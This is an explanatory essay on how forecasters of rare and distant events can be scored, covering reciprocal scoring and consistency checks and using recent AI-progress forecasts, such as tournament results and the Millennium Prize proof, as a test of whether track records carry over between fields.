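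Even good indicators of rare events produce many false alarms. Tetlock and colleagues, replying to Taleb, illustrate superforecasters' skill with a warning system that catches half of the real events and gives a false alarm in 16% of the cases where no event occurs. If the event happens one year in ten, there are about three false alarms for every correct one. If it happens one year in 1,000, there are about 320. Such a system might still be worth having if the event would be catastrophic enough and precautions are cheap.

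### Scoring dates before the event has happened

An evaluator can score part of a forecast of an event's date before the event happens, because the forecast contains a probability for every deadline, such as a 10% chance by 2028 and a 30% chance by 2035. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores for all these deadlines. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* shows that this sum is still a proper scoring rule if it stops at a fixed cut-off.

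The method can't score an expected date. Two people might give the event the same probability in every year up to 2035, while one expects it soon afterwards and the other thinks it may take until 2500. Their expected dates are centuries apart, but nothing that happens before 2035 can show who is right. A forecast of the median date, by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, does not have this problem.

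The Australian researchers who developed the method used it for floods and strong winds, where every run of the forecasting system provides a new case. With a single distant event, it gives better scores to people who expect nothing to happen, and someone who said the event would never happen has a perfect score until it does. Suppose one forecaster adds 5 percentage points to the cumulative chance every year and another adds 1 point. After six years without the event, their squared errors for the yearly deadlines add up to 0.23 for the first and 0.009 for the second. Yet if the first forecaster is right, there was a 70% chance that six years would pass without the event.

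### Checking that probabilities fit together

An evaluator can sometimes show that a forecaster has made a mistake without knowing any outcomes. If someone gives a 15% chance of a war by 2040 and a 10% chance by 2050, at least one figure must be wrong. Correcting an inconsistency can guarantee a better score. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing, the squared errors will be 0.16 and 0.36, a total of 0.52, whoever wins. Changing both figures to 50% lowers the total to 0.50.

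For risks that add up over time, the check uses the same formula as the 3/*n* rule. If the yearly risk is *f*, the chance of at least one event in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ

A yearly risk of 1% means a 63.4% chance over a century. Some people add the yearly risks and get 100%, while others leave the risk at 1%. Tetlock and colleagues used forecasters' five-year probabilities to calculate what they should have said for 10 and 25 years. The forecasters' answers differed from these figures by 8 percentage points on average, and most people who had given a five-year risk of at least 10% raised it too little for the longer periods. The nuclear specialists came closest to the calculated figures and were also the more accurate group on those questions.

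Consistency measures whether a forecaster reasons correctly from their own starting point, which may be badly wrong. A forecaster who puts the yearly risk at 0.001% and one who puts it at 5% can both pass the test. The formula also assumes a constant risk, so a forecaster who expects a danger to fade may fail the test without having made a mistake.

In *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021) list consistency, reasoning ability and a habit of revising forecasts in small steps among the traits associated with accuracy, but report that past accuracy predicts future accuracy better than any of them. Someone choosing forecasters for distant questions should therefore look first at their scores on settled questions, although nobody knows how well those scores predict accuracy on distant ones.

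### Scoring forecasters against one another

Paying forecasters for accuracy is difficult when the outcome is a catastrophe. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of an employee estimating the risk that their firm will go bankrupt. If it does, nobody will pay the reward, so the employee does best by reporting no risk. The same applies to forecasts of a disaster that would make prizes worthless.

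*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a reward that doesn't depend on the outcome. The organiser divides people with strong track records into two separate groups and rewards each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, the best strategy is to do the same. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later used the method for questions too far in the future to settle.

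Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers encourages serious research only if they expect each other to do it. Suppose three people forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all do serious research and say 500 million, but they could also all say zero, and then none of them would gain by changing their answer. Karger and colleagues show that the agreement on zero breaks down if everyone knows that at least one person will do the research, and believes that anyone else who did it would reach the same answer.

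They tested the method on ten questions that could be settled within a month, on subjects such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third only by lottery. The table shows the median errors on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

| Reward | Error of the central forecast | Error across the whole range |
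|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

For the central forecast, rewarding participants for matching superforecasters worked about as well as rewarding them for accuracy. For the whole range of possible values, it worked slightly but significantly worse. Both did better than the lottery. But participants had reason to think the superforecasters were better informed than they were, and Lehmann points out that in the proposed method, two equally skilled groups would predict each other. Skilled forecasters might also be better at colluding. In an experiment with a related method, players who met repeatedly soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, and people paid a fixed fee were more honest.

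Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using information that only they have. Karger and colleagues reply that if each person has a 10% chance of finding a piece of information, a team of 50 has only a 0.5% chance of missing it. However, one person's discovery barely changes the team's median forecast unless that person convinces many teammates.

The score measures how well people predict what another skilled group thinks, so it cannot detect an error that both groups share. Karger and colleagues asked two teams how various policies would affect American deaths from Covid. The teams gave fairly similar answers, but, as with interest-rate cuts, no outcome could show whether they were right. In the 1997 survey on nuclear war, the specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used within a century at 40% on average, and the other forecasters put it at 42%. Each group would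 have earned an excellent score for predicting the other, whatever the true risk was.

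## Whether a good record carries over: the case of AI progress

A forecaster's overall record averages over subjects, so it can hide poor performance in one of them. Suppose someone gives each of 1,000 events a 10% chance. Of the 900 events in politics, 10% happen, and of the 100 in technology, 40% do. Overall, 13% happen, which looks like decent calibration, but anyone who relied on the technology forecasts was badly misled.

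Prediction markets show a milder version of this. *The knowability of the future* compares prices with outcomes for about a million settled contracts in twelve domains. Overall, events happened about as often as the prices implied, but EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. Pooling domains can hide large differences in calibration, according to *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026).

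AI progress is a useful test of whether trust in forecasters should carry over from one field to another. People with excellent records on geopolitics have made many forecasts about AI, and the outcomes have become known quickly.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were superforecasters, whose records came mostly from short-term geopolitical questions, and others were experts on the threats. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been settled, and the institute published the scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

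Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, with figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
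| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On these four outcomes, the superforecasters' average log score is 2.60 and the experts' is 1.55. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.69.

The experts had no such lead across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups made the opposite mistake on green technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

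On all of these questions, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about green technology. Optimism about their own subjects, as well as knowledge, may therefore have contributed to their better AI forecasts.

Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The institute points out that the questions favored these rules, because many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

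The tournament also tested whether near-term accuracy was correlated with views about the distant future. Experts had put the risk of human extinction from AI much higher than superforecasters had, and months of debate did not bring their estimates together. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was significant, so near-term accuracy gave no reason to favour one group's view over the other's.

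This is only weak evidence that accuracy and long-run judgement are unrelated, because luck in the scores pulls such correlations towards zero. If half the variation in scores was luck, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as about 0.14, and in a sample of 169 people a correlation must reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. For now, the scores are no reason to prefer either group's view of the long-run risk. A small further test in 2030 will be whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has said that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, though only five experts answered.

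### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and the advances they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

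| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

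Todd had been more optimistic about the first two than most forecasters, so most of them were even further off. But forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now.

The timing of the review makes it slightly more likely to find forecasts that were too low than forecasts that were too high. When a quantity only goes up, a forecast for December can prove too low in July, but nobody can show that it was too high until December has passed. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may still turn out to be too high. But the timing cannot explain why the FrontierMath forecast was off by a factor of three with a few months to go.

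The choice of forecasts matters more. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades the loudest public predictions about AI, had counted one success, the olympiad gold medal, among five settled predictions by September. The failures included claims that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that it would make radiologists obsolete. Someone who read only this list would conclude that people overestimate AI. Surveys that ask many people the same question are better evidence, because nobody picked the answers for being bold.

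### The Millennium Prize forecast

The largest surprise was in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven problems, called the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In a survey from December 2024 that Todd cites, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of this kind. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. In September, OpenAI's system solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids.

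A year earlier, in *Wave 2* (2025) of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the problems by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

Many people with low forecasts started from the base rate. One solution in 25 years is 4% a year, close to the 5% that top forecasters gave in 2026. But that rate comes from human mathematicians and may be a poor guide to a new kind of solver. Others had a theory about what AI lacked. They wrote that it could not produce deep conceptual breakthroughs, or that it would need entirely new architectures. In June 2025 the Clay Institute's president said that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

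People with high forecasts pointed to rising benchmark scores and to a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company might solve one of the problems within a year and a half. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who describes his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, gave this statement the most weight and forecast 40% for 2030, double the typical answer. A rival company solved one 20 months after the statement.

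For 2027, however, Mayland said 2%. The Clay Institute recognises a solution only when at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally accept it. He read the LEAP question as requiring this recognition, so a solution would have had to be published by the end of 2025. On that reading, the question will settle as "no" for 2027 even though AI solved the problem in 2026. Mayland's Brier score will then be 0.0004, and someone who foresaw the proof and said 90% will score 0.81.

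Other versions of the question are even stricter. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. In June 2026 the median answer was December 2035, though only 17 people had made forecasts. Alexander cites the 5% without saying how that question would be settled. The figure was far too high if the question required an official prize in 2026, but if it required a proof, as Alexander interprets it, the forecasters were badly surprised.

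### Failed methods or bad luck

Alexander calls AI a forecasting anomaly, a field in which techniques that work elsewhere fail. This is plausibly because good geopolitical forecasters look up how often similar events have happened, expect things mostly to stay as they are and distrust bold announcements. These habits work well for coups and treaties, because dramatic change is rare and there are many past cases. In a field where the leading systems improve every few months, all three lead forecasters to underestimate progress.

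Some of the experts Alexander talked to deny there is a problem. Well-calibrated forecasters should see about one in 20 of their 5% events happen, so one such event is little evidence against them.

Even several misses may be weaker evidence than they look. If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But the outcomes all depended on the general pace of AI progress, much as Senate races depend on the national mood. If they were as closely linked as possible, so that the least likely one never happened without the others, the chance of all four was the same as the chance of the least likely one, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43.

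The olympiad result also raises the problem of counting questions that settle early. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, points out that a question about whether something will happen by 2030 can settle only as "yes" before then, just as the backtest question about Queen Elizabeth could settle only as "no". Lehmann simulated a perfect forecaster, whose forecasts looked too low until every deadline had passed. In data from Metaculus, only 35 of 2,018 events had deadlines still to come, and all 35 had happened. Including them raised the share of events that happened, at a given forecast, by about 1.5 percentage points.

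The tournament asked in which year AI would win olympiad gold. If AI had not done so by mid-2025, that question would probably still be open and would not have counted among the 38. Based on the superforecasters' forecasts, the chance of the other three outcomes all happening was about 1 in 740 if the outcomes were independent. If they were closely linked, the chance was as high as 7.2%, or 1 in 14, and forecasters with sound methods could be that unlucky.

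But one unexpected burst of progress can excuse only the forecasts people made before it. The LEAP panel answered in August and September 2025, after the olympiad result, and still underestimated progress. The 5% forecast came almost a year after that. Errors in the same direction, year after year, suggest that many skilled forecasters did not adjust enough.

Forecasting has still had some success in this field. An earlier Metaculus analysis of all its AI questions found that its forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. On yes-or-no questions, the Brier score that critics had called close to chance was 0.207, which is 17% better than the score for always saying 50%. Some people without any special track record have also forecast AI well.

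### Capabilities and everything else

In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, forecast AI progress in 2025 for a survey by the website AI Digest. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table shows some of the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
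|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for AI's abilities were fairly close, apart from Cybench, while those for its effects on business and public opinion were off by factors of about two and three. The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, and some participants had probably seen this result before they answered. Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so near-term scores did not show whose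 long-term view was better, as in the 2022 tournament.

Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that a good record of forecasting AI's abilities is not a reason to trust someone's forecasts about its politics. The main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and AI assistants in wide use by 2026. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda, an internet divided into separate ideological camps, and AI that changed people's political views. By his own account, the propaganda was less widespread than he had feared and he was probably wrong about persuasion, and the internet did not divide. *AI 2027*, a scenario that he and others published in 2025, forecast that China would bring its AI laboratories under central control by mid-2026, but the laboratories still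 compete independently.

Nardo thinks politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine what happens with AI. If so, the people with the best records on AI are losing their advantage. Forecasters have no steady trend to extend when they predict whether job losses will cause a populist backlash or whether the United States and China will negotiate.

Two scenarios by overlapping groups of people are a small sample, and scoring them requires choosing which of their many claims to count. The AI Digest survey is broader and supports the same conclusion. But the economy can't simply be classed as unpredictable. Forecasters who expected little change in growth and employment were right, and they followed the same rule that did badly for AI's abilities. A record seems to carry over only as far as the method behind it suits the new subject. Kokotajlo's method was largely to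 take existing trends in AI seriously.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* raises the same doubt about AI forecasting systems. It quotes respondents who say these systems excel on weather, sports and financial data but struggle with geopolitical questions where data are sparse. If they are right, success on the first kind of question is little reason to rely on the systems for the second.

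### Why the trends continued

Trend extrapolation also did well at predicting when AI forecasters would arrive. In a LEAP survey that the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. People who extended the line of past scores had long predicted 2026 or 2027, according to Alexander, and the July 2026 results largely confirmed their prediction. A year earlier, de Neufville had thought that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting because they seemed poor at producing new insights. His theory about how the models worked misled him more than extending the trend would have.

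Forecasters can extend a trend without knowing which invention will come next, provided the combined effect of all the inventions keeps growing at a similar rate. In March 2025 Todd listed four sources of progress: more training on text, training by trial and error, more computation for each answer, and better software for letting models act as agents. All four continued to produce gains. When progress has several sources, it can continue even if one slows. Developers also tuned their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which helps explain why those scores kept rising.

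Someone extrapolating a trend still has to choose the right scale. Todd admits he did not at first fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is comparable to one from 10% to 20%. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives 8% after two more years, while doubling each year gives 16%.

Anyone extrapolating a trend also has to choose which period to extrapolate from. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell from the scores whether the faster pace would last. Todd often forecast a rate halfway between the old pace and the new one, which turned out to be too slow. Trend extrapolation looks more straightforward now than it was then, because we know which trend continued. There was also no trend from which to predict the Navier–Stokes proof, because AI had not solved any Millennium Prize Problems before September 2026.

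Revenue forecasts depend heavily on the growth rate chosen. Many respondents to the AI Digest survey assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, but the three companies' revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025. From $30.4 billion, revenue would reach $91 billion at the end of 2026 if it tripled, and $146 billion if it grew 4.8-fold again.

If the faster rate continued until the end of 2030, these companies would earn more than $70 trillion a year, over half of the world's current economic output. The growth must therefore slow eventually, but the past figures do not show when. Early in its growth, a quantity that will level off at 100 looks almost the same as one that will level off at 1,000. When both have reached 4, the first is growing only about 4% more slowly than it would without any limit, and ordinary noise can easily hide that difference.

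AI progress could fall below its current trend if companies run short of money, electricity or chips, or rise above it if AI takes over more of the work of improving AI, which is the central idea of *AI 2027*. Individual benchmarks stop being useful before either happens, because a model that scores 94% on FrontierMath can barely raise its score, however much its real ability improves.

Governments could also change the trend deliberately, for example by agreeing to limit the computing power that companies may use. The old trend line would then be a poor guide, like the economic models that Lucas criticised. To estimate the limit's effect, forecasters would need to know how much past progress came from computing power and how much from better methods, but the line combines the two.
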